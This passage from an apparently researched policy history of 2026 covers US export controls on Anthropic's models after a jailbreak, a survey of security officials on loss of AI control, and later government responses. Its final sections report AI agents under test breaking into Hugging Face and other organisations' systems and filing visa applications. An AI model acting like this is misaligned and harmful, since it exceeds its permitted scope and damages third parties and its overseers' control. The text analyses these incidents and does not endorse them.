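On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

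In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the testers. It also promised to share its reports on attackers before publishing them and to provide computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended testing that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

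Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring it and that the exact terms of the promises remain secret.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter stopped harmless coding requests more often too, and passed them to an older model. According to the company, the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did judge the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why Lutnick needed to act within hours.

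### Foreign spies or political leverage

Officials were already worried about foreign access to Mythos before Amazon found anything. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a report in *The Washington Post* that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off such a company when asked. The newspaper also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

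*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never mentioned this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. The company already barred customers in China, so the order mainly affected other customers.

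The jailbreak itself is weaker evidence of a threat from foreign intelligence. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026)). David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, claimed that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw, which Anthropic denied. Anthropic wrote that the technique had revealed several software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them completed it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was judging its own product, but if the result is right, the jailbreak would have given Chinese intelligence nothing it couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

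Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Officials reportedly did not plan similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

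Revenge is a poor explanation for the outcome. None of the published commitments concerns surveillance or weapons, which the Pentagon would surely have raised if it had been directing the talks. On 26 June, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic was therefore not the only target, though it received a threat of prosecution rather than a request.

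Officials more likely wanted leverage over testing. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for Trump's executive order on AI security, signed ten days before the letter. The order could not compel a company to do anything, but an export licence could. The officials probably worried about foreign hackers and also wanted to show what happened to a company that did not take that threat seriously.

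### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary whose bureau runs export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was needed, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but is-informed letters do not require their formal approval.

When Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy, Kessler would not say whether Jassy had raised concerns. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. She asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, and he pointed to CAISI. The reported pressure from the National Security Agency partly supports him, since it means the concern was older than the call, but Lutnick sent the letter the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

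Kessler's remarks about is-informed letters also left a question about procedure unanswered. Four House members, two from each party, had pointed out to Lutnick that the law on emerging technologies has its own interagency and public notice process, and had asked whether the department followed it (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

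A review can change a decision, as in 2023, when other agencies reportedly stopped a chip sale that Commerce wanted to allow. If officials had spent a day consulting in June 2026, they might have learned that the order would shut out American defenders and the foreign engineers at Anthropic who could help with a repair.

Kessler told the committee he expected the government to adopt public standards for judging frontier models (Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the executive order's voluntary process. That comes close to admitting that the letter made the process less voluntary. On 3 August five senators wrote to six senior officials to ask what standards and legal powers the administration was using and who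 made the decisions (U.S. Senate (2026)).

### Proliferation as use by foreigners

Lutnick's letter was meant to stop foreigners from using a model that stayed on American servers, not to prevent theft. Nobody publicly accused a foreign power of stealing the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Andrew Reddie, a Berkeley researcher, describes what crosses the border in such cases as "access to capability rather than possession of technology" (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Biden's officials had done the opposite in January 2025, when they controlled the weights and left paid access alone. They had also presumed approval for 18 allies, whereas Lutnick's letter applied the same restriction to a British bank repairing its software and a Russian intelligence officer.

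The emphasis on foreigners came partly from the law, because export controls cannot stop an American from using an American product. Officials had first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, so they may have welcomed a shutdown for everyone. But the suspicion of the Korean company and the reason Lutnick gave in his letter both concerned foreign users, and neither would apply to an American criminal gang. When Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, he stopped sorting individual users by nationality and relied on a list of approved organisations. By 30 June he was relying on Anthropic's filters, which also apply to American criminals.

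The free-market R Street Institute argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's servers were one, so the shutdown took less than five hours. A similar letter could not have shut down Kimi K2.7.

Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, called the order "baffling" (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*), because the same administration was loosening controls on chips for China while cutting allies off from Anthropic's models. A company in Shanghai could apply to buy thousands of H200 chips and train its own model, but a hospital in Toronto could not use Fable 5 to check its network. The order also weakened the administration's case for spreading American AI, which depended on other countries trusting that the supply would last. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power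 over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

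## What national security practitioners say when surveyed

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, collected 111 completed questionnaires from American national security practitioners about what they expected of AI. The survey opened three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Historians usually have to infer officials' beliefs about AI from their decisions and speeches, which also reflect politics and commercial pressure. The survey's respondents answered in confidence, and IST asked many of them to give numbers.

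### Who answered

According to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), IST sent 350 survey invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the sample was not random. It offered $150 for answering more than 70 questions, which it expected to take 30 to 50 minutes. Almost a third of those invited finished the survey, 16 of them in an interview.

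Eighty-seven per cent of respondents worked for the US government or had done so, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former NSC senior directors. Of those with government experience, 47 per cent had served in the Defense Department, 36 per cent in the State Department and 33 per cent in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the NSC staff. Only 9 per cent, about nine people, had worked at the Commerce Department, which runs both export controls and CAISI. The results have no separate category for the Treasury, which led the response to Mythos.

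Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report how many respondents were still in government. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author, said at the launch that many were (Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The proportion matters because former officials no longer see current intelligence. Officials dismissed in 2025 may also judge the government's readiness more harshly than colleagues who stayed.

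The respondents were also unusually interested in AI. Ninety-three per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. People who think AI is mostly hype are less likely to complete a 50-minute questionnaire about it, and the authors acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who consider the subject important. The results therefore better reflect what AI specialists tell a cabinet secretary than what the secretary believes.

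### Misuse and its likely perpetrators

IST asked respondents to rank the three greatest threats from AI to American national security. Seventy-two per cent included "adversarial misuse", such as AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems tied for third with humans gradually ceding decisions to AI, at 39 per cent each.

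The first result shows that practitioners worry more about dangerous uses of AI than about anything else on the list. It does not show whose uses worry them, because "adversarial misuse" could mean misuse by a Chinese intelligence service or by a gang that extorts hospitals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no overall percentage for concern about AI spreading to non-state groups. The nearest evidence comes from optional sections that specialists answered.

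Forty-two people, mostly cybersecurity experts, completed the section on cyber attacks. Sixty-eight per cent put the lower barrier for less-skilled attackers among their top three challenges, just behind the speed of attacks at 70 per cent. Ninety per cent saw a high or critical risk in AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the ability that had made Mythos alarming. Most expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, although 81 per cent thought it very likely to improve every kind of defence listed.

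In written answers, several respondents said AI would mainly exploit ordinary weaknesses that organisations had never fixed, and that a large company would get the new defensive tools long before a rural power utility or a town's water system. On that view, criminal groups gain a great deal from AI even if it helps defenders on average, because these groups can choose the victims whose defences are furthest behind.

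Only 25 people answered the section on biological and chemical weapons, so each accounts for about four percentage points. Fifty-two per cent thought AI helped attackers more than defenders, and 12 per cent thought the reverse. Seventy per cent believed that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development or would within three years. Respondents disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes were the main threat. Some also doubted that designing a pathogen was the hard part, and one wrote that it was "not nearly as important as the ability to actually grow pathogens in a lab".

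Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was surprised by how much these respondents agreed about the biological risk. According to Mauro, she said at the launch event that she heard less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Security officials may know more about who wants such weapons, or they may underestimate how hard the laboratory work is. The second possibility is a reason not to treat their 70 per cent figure as a technical finding.

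One respondent thought the decisive contest in the spread of AI might be over "which models become the default infrastructure for third-country governments", rather than over weapons. David Sacks had made much the same argument for selling American AI abroad, so at least part of his case had some support among security specialists.

### Losing control

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

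The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this result in its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which said that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". The 33 per cent was the median probability that respondents gave for losing control, which means that half of them gave a probability at least that high, not that a third of them expected it to happen. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, overstated the result at the launch when she called respondents "very confident" that it would happen.

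It is also unclear what respondents were imagining. The report refers to AI operating outside human control, while the press release adds "with no way to regain it". An AI agent that escaped a test environment for an afternoon would fit only the first description. The report paraphrases the question without giving its exact wording.

The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents had the milder event in mind. IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most respondents put the chance below 5 per cent, while 40 per cent put it at 5 per cent or higher, including 26 per cent who put it at 10 per cent or higher. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. If respondents had meant a permanent loss of control over powerful systems when they gave a median of 33 per cent, many of them must also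 have expected such a loss to turn out fairly well in most cases.

Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable signs would precede AI with human-level abilities in every field, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. The median respondent expected such a system in 2032. Among the 42 who answered the cyber section, nobody was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. Almost half said it depended entirely on how the system had been set up.

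### The risk respondents would accept

In the report's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, recall a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942. He had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether to go ahead. Shanahan and Reiner wanted to know how officials would make a similar choice about AI.

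Besides the question about a catastrophe before 2050, IST asked what chance of catastrophe would be worth accepting for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. Thirty-five per cent of respondents set the limit below 1 per cent. Twenty-six per cent set it at 5 per cent or more, including the 12 per cent of respondents who would tolerate a chance of 20 per cent or higher. Another 24 per cent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

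Respondents chose from ranges, such as 1 per cent to just under 5 per cent. The analysts then checked whether each person's estimate of the risk fell in a higher range than the limit, the same range or a lower one. They could do this for only 56 people, because the other 55 did not give a concrete answer to both questions.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
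|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

IST added the first two rows to get its headline figure of 61 per cent who rate the risk "at or above" the level they find acceptable. Suppose a former official thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent and would accept up to 4 per cent. Both figures fall in the 1 to 5 per cent range, so IST counts her in the 61 per cent, even though her estimate is half her limit. Someone who estimated 4 per cent and would accept only 2 per cent would be in the same row.

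Only the 25 people in the first row clearly saw more risk than they would accept, fewer than half of the 56 and less than a quarter of everyone surveyed. An appendix to the report is nonetheless headed "Most experts place the AI-catastrophe risk above their own acceptable threshold". Even if IST had drawn the 56 at random, the margin of error on the 61 per cent figure would be about 13 points either way, so IST could not be sure of a majority.

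The two questions don't measure quite the same risk either. The first covers a catastrophe from anyone's AI, including China's, while the second covers the risk respondents would accept to pursue leadership. A respondent might put the danger at 6 per cent if America races ahead and 5 per cent if it holds back, since others would continue. If her stated limit is 3 per cent, IST would record that the risk exceeds it, but she might still want America to race, because holding back would reduce the risk by only one percentage point.

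Respondents gave moderate answers to a more direct question. Thirty-eight per cent wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Only 12 per cent wanted to "strongly prioritize safety". Their disagreement about how much risk to accept is more useful to know. Among people who might brief the same president, some consider a one-in-a-hundred chance of 10 million deaths too high, while others would tolerate a one-in-five chance.

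GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted a broader group, 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The experts judged that, without further action, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With reasonable and affordable precautions, the number fell to five. These figures do not show that AI experts in general are more worried than security practitioners, although they look more alarming, because the study's definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which a single large hurricane can cause. The study also compares the risk with and without precautions, which IST did not do, and this comparison is more useful to a minister deciding whether precautions are worth the cost.

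### Obstacles to action

When IST asked what most hindered defence against AI threats, 59 per cent of respondents chose the speed of the government's response. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. Legal and regulatory frameworks came next at 48 per cent, followed by coordination between government and companies at 38 per cent.

Respondents criticised the government's expertise more harshly in their written answers, complaining that senior officials lacked technical knowledge and that the government depended on companies to explain what their own products could do. Some thought this let companies steer policy to benefit their profits. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described the government's inability to check the companies' claims as one of the main findings.

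That complaint is too broad, because CAISI had been testing frontier models for about two years. Respondents had better grounds for writing that no process existed for turning a warning into a decision. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, a day after a telephone call from Amazon's chief executive, but it had no published standard for what should happen when someone finds a flaw in a model's safeguards.

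Respondents had more confidence in testing than in diplomacy. The report gives two figures, 74 and 79 per cent, for the share who thought model testing would be effective against catastrophic risks, while only 44 per cent thought international coordination would be. Yet 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed. Some supporters doubted that anyone could enforce such agreements but evidently thought a weak agreement was worth trying.

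Of the 42 people in the cyber section, 93 per cent favoured some regulatory standard for AI cyber risks. Thirty-six per cent wanted federal rules combined with rules for each industry, 31 per cent wanted rules for each industry alone, and 26 per cent wanted compulsory federal requirements across all industries. The Institute for Security and Technology described the whole 93 per cent as favouring "mandatory regulations", but only the last option was clearly compulsory. These specialists still wanted more than the voluntary testing in Trump's order of 2 June. A few people in the wider survey disagreed with the general mood, and one complained that leaders had focused so much on risk that they were holding back innovation.

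Respondents were worried about misuse and wanted tests, but they doubted that the institutions above them could act. If their answers are honest, the main obstacle in 2026 was not a failure by specialists to notice the danger. This fits the view that interests and institutions block many warnings. However, respondents were judging organisations they had worked in or left, and people tend to blame the system before they question the strength of their own case.

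### The funder and the calendar

The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey and had partnered with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) on the project since October 2025. It campaigns for government testing of AI models and for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. According to *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, the funder wanted to connect technical research with policy decisions. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the report's four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in eliciting probabilities.

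There is no sign that the funder, the Future of Life Institute, altered any answers. It is more likely to have influenced which questions IST asked and which results it promoted. The project set out to measure views on loss of control and tolerance for catastrophe, which are central to the institute's campaigns. A funder that sold chips might have asked how much risk the country should accept by letting China take the lead. The 61 per cent headline also made the respondents look more united than they were.

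The survey's timing also makes its results hard to interpret. IST opened it shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos and kept it open through the cancelled signing in May, the order of 2 June and the export controls ten days later. It closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that answers may have depended on when people gave them, but do not compare early answers with late ones. There is also no earlier survey of the same group, so the high concern about software flaws could be a reaction to Mythos or a view that respondents had held for years. Repeating the same questions would help to show how much a shock changes specialists' minds.

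IST also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. This probably had little effect on a lead as large as 72 per cent to 51, but it could have affected close results, such as the ranking of military risks. Respondents ranked decisions moving too fast for human commanders first and fully autonomous lethal weapons second.

### Congress, crisis exercises and local officials

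Members of Congress have said much less about these dangers in public. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), an analysis posted online, used Anthropic's Claude to research every sitting member's stated position. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Only a few members had spoken about it as a serious prospect, whereas the median practitioner in IST's survey expected it within six years.

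The method may explain part of that gap. A legislator who says nothing about AGI may privately expect it but think that raising it would win no votes, and a language model used to assess hundreds of politicians' statements will get some of them wrong. IST's respondents answered confidentially and didn't have to please voters. But public silence still matters, because an official who wants a law on frontier models needs members of Congress who will argue for it openly.

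Exercises come closer than surveys to showing what officials would do. In its Day After AGI series, the research organisation RAND asks participants to play the president's most senior security advisers in an imagined crisis. One scenario, *Robot Insurgency*, begins with cyber attacks on American infrastructure whose source is unknown. Participants prioritised finding out who was responsible, because a response suited to a foreign government would be wrong for an AI system acting on its own. They also found that the government had prepared few options for responding to such a system.

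Their choice makes sense, but it could cause delays in a real crisis. In the first hours, an advanced model might produce similar attacks whether a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or nobody controlled it. RAND decided what the players knew and when, so the exercise cannot show how likely such a crisis is. It does support the complaint of IST's respondents that nobody has decided in advance what response a warning sign should trigger.

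The best evidence for comparing officials' views over time is older and comes from lower levels of government. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and in 2023, after it. Most officials supported government oversight of AI, and support among Republicans grew from a minority to a majority. Many also said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

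These officials worried about surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and few would handle questions about model weights or chips. The change among Republicans is still relevant because it followed the widely noticed release of ChatGPT, while the same president was in office. ChatGPT may not have caused the change, since news coverage and party leaders' statements also changed in those months.

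### Overconfidence and rare catastrophes

Much of IST's survey depends on whether experienced officials can put sensible numbers on uncertain events. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested this with nearly 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. They made over 60,000 judgements about how likely it was that statements he could check were true. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he reports that the great majority were overconfident and that they were too ready to believe a statement was true. Two minutes of training noticeably improved their judgements.

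The first bias would make a person's probabilities too extreme, so an official who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent may be underestimating it. The second could have the opposite effect, because asking how likely AI is to kill 10 million people could produce a higher estimate of that risk than asking how likely it is not to. IST could have checked for this by asking half its respondents the opposite question. Without that check, nobody knows whether the answers are too high or too low, and Friedman's results cannot be used to adjust them.

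His test is also a poor guide to very small probabilities. When officials answer ordinary factual questions, gross overconfidence soon shows in their scores. But if the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and an official says 1 per cent, she is wrong by a factor of ten and her score on a standard accuracy test would hardly change. She would need hundreds of comparable cases to discover the mistake, and she has none because there has never been an AI catastrophe on the scale IST described.

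Some respondents to IST's survey made mistakes when forecasting with probabilities, which is a small reason for caution about its results. IST asked each person for the dates by which human-level AI and superintelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having arrived. The dates should get later as the chance rises. Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave dates in an impossible order, and two more gave theirs exactly backwards. The analysts reversed the backwards answers and kept only the middle date from the other 17. Some of these mistakes were surely due to haste in a long questionnaire. Still, IST's comparison of risk with tolerance can depend on whether a respondent chose "below 1 per cent" or the range just above it, which is a finer distinction than putting three dates in order.

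## July to December 2026: break-ins by AI agents and a White House task force

In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cut off Anthropic's newest models because foreign spies might misuse them. A month later OpenAI was internally testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No spies helped them. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It had disclosed a fourth case by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on growing concern in Washington.

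### How the break-ins changed the agenda

Controls on proliferation offered no protection, because nobody had stolen these models or bought access to them under a false name. Export licences, customer checks and defences against theft apply when a model, or the use of it, passes from its developer to someone else. The OpenAI breach began earlier, with a model the company had not yet released.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied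 an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

As written, the bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million from outside customers in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's unreleased model had earned nothing, and the attack began inside a test. Lieu and Moran wrote a bill about loss of control but still assumed that the danger starts when a company offers a model to others.

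The White House was slower to respond in public. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August it was working with companies on safety measures in secret while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy. Its new task force on AI first met on 15 October and commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). The first two subjects were familiar, but the third was an addition. Trump's 2025 Action Plan had treated control as a matter of reliability, and under his June order, models were tested only for hacking. The summer's break-ins are the most likely reason for the addition.

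Foreign misuse remained a concern. The day after that meeting, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the interview. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as rivals that America had to stay ahead of. He also mentioned a recent case in which the FBI had charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms, though he did not say that a state was behind it.

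### An unpublished testing framework

In August officials finished the voluntary testing framework that Trump's June order required. The White House says it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to release the details, according to Semafor.

People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only the top American developers' best products and exempt cheaper software. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department manages the reviews and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put models through them. If so, Commerce kept the testing work that the intelligence agencies had tried to take from it in the spring.

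A Semafor columnist, not an official, made the case for secrecy. He argued that the tests are mainly useful for giving the government advance knowledge of what is coming, which could help it attack and defend computer networks, and that a government would want to keep such knowledge private. He added that there was not much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. There is also a practical reason for secrecy, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them.

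AI safety advocates objected that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, and that people outside the government cannot tell whether its tests are any good. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* claims that the White House has already applied its framework arbitrarily and unfairly, and warns against giving any president wide discretion to shut down the models of companies he dislikes.

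The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test questions and results than for the rules. Officials could publish the score at which a model becomes a concern, and what happens to a model that reaches it, without helping hackers. Companies would then know how the rules applied to them, and outsiders could check whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. Anthropic had particular reason to want that assurance after the events of June.

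The framework would also have come too late to help Hugging Face. A review that begins 30 days before release gives officials little information about a model that a company has been running internally for months.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, days after discussing AI safeguards with Xi Jinping at their summit, Trump signed an accord with Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), each company promised to set up strong internal controls to monitor what its AI can do, create a team to run them, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to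 oversee the team.

Publicly listed American companies already handle their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but the law requires them to do so and sets standards for the auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force too.

The accord is better suited than the August framework to addressing loss of control, because a company's internal controls can apply to a model long before its release. A competent team and auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was not properly sealed. But none of the four reported commitments deals with thieves or foreign customers, and a company that breaks its promise faces no stated penalty.

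On the last point, Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office and a former Silicon Valley investor, and other officials told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, which could rival those of ordinary regulation. This is partly right, since a company that tells investors it has controls it lacks risks being sued. But securities law protects investors from false statements, so it would not help a hospital whose network an agent had entered if the company had honestly told its shareholders that its controls were weak.

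### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He called it the Super Intelligence Force; five days earlier, he had ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". AI researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, but Trump applies it to all AI, so the name does not mean that he expects such systems soon. In late November he was still promoting the term, and said the US stock market regulator would make it compulsory (The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026)).

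Clayton chairs the Force. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and his confirmation hearing as intelligence director was only in July. The charter names three vice chairs: Kupor, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. Hindustan Times reports that Vice President Vance and defense secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and that David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*).

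The charter requires the Force to examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and the emergency services. Its report to Trump must cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards.

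The task force divided up the work at its first meeting, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and NDTV.

| Work | Leader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | See that the companies carry out their commitments |
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | Design a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks |
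| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Protect essential services such as power and water |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Coordinate the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies |
| Risk study | David Sacks | Assess cyber, biological and control risks with the president's science advisers |

These appointments gave officials who distrust regulation some of the most important work. Curi places Sacks and Michael among those wary of anything that might slow companies down, and Bessent and Wiles among those who have quietly encouraged some oversight. Sacks, who had talked Trump out of signing the testing order in May, now leads the study of the risks, and Michael is designing the system for reporting them. Bessent, who had led the response to Mythos, leads none of the five pieces of work. Sacks's study will draw on experts including Nobel laureates, so its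 conclusions may differ from his own views, but he can influence which questions the experts answer.

Accounts differ on the Force's deadline. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027. MeriTalk (2026) dates the Force from Trump's announcement, which would make it 1 February.

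### "You are responsible"

The Force's first case was minor. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to a *New York Times* report cited by MeriTalk. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The phrase "delayed notification" suggests that officials thought they had heard about the applications too late.

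Clayton was blunter on television on 17 October, saying Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He told companies whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems, and cited the case as one reason the Force was considering compulsory incident reports.

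On 29 September, the day he signed the accord, Trump, by contrast, vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He has repeatedly argued that more regulation would help China catch up.

Trump and Clayton disagree less than their tone suggests. Clayton wants companies to report and repair damage after it happens, which need not delay any model's release, and like Trump, he said he did not want to hold developers back. A requirement to get permission before release would conflict with Trump's promise much more directly. Compulsory reporting would still be a notable change, because Trump scrapped Biden's reporting requirements on his first day back in office. In February 2026 his staff also told the leader of the Utah Senate that they were "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required reports of safety incidents within 15 days (Broadband Breakfast's *White House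 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). They may have objected mainly to a state writing the rule. If so, Trump would find a federal version easier to accept.

It is less clear how Clayton would hold a company responsible under existing law. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that signed the accord and ignored it might face a case. Criminal charges would be harder to bring, because American hacking laws generally punish people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face.

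The Justice Department's plans focus on misuse, the older concern. It announced its own AI task force on 5 November. According to the founding memorandum, quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department wants to protect American leadership from misuse by foreign states, international criminal gangs, and people or companies engaged in fraud "or other unlawful conduct". Its lawyers may interpret the last phrase broadly enough to cover a careless developer, but the memorandum does not mention systems that act against their developer's wishes.

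### A task force instead of rules

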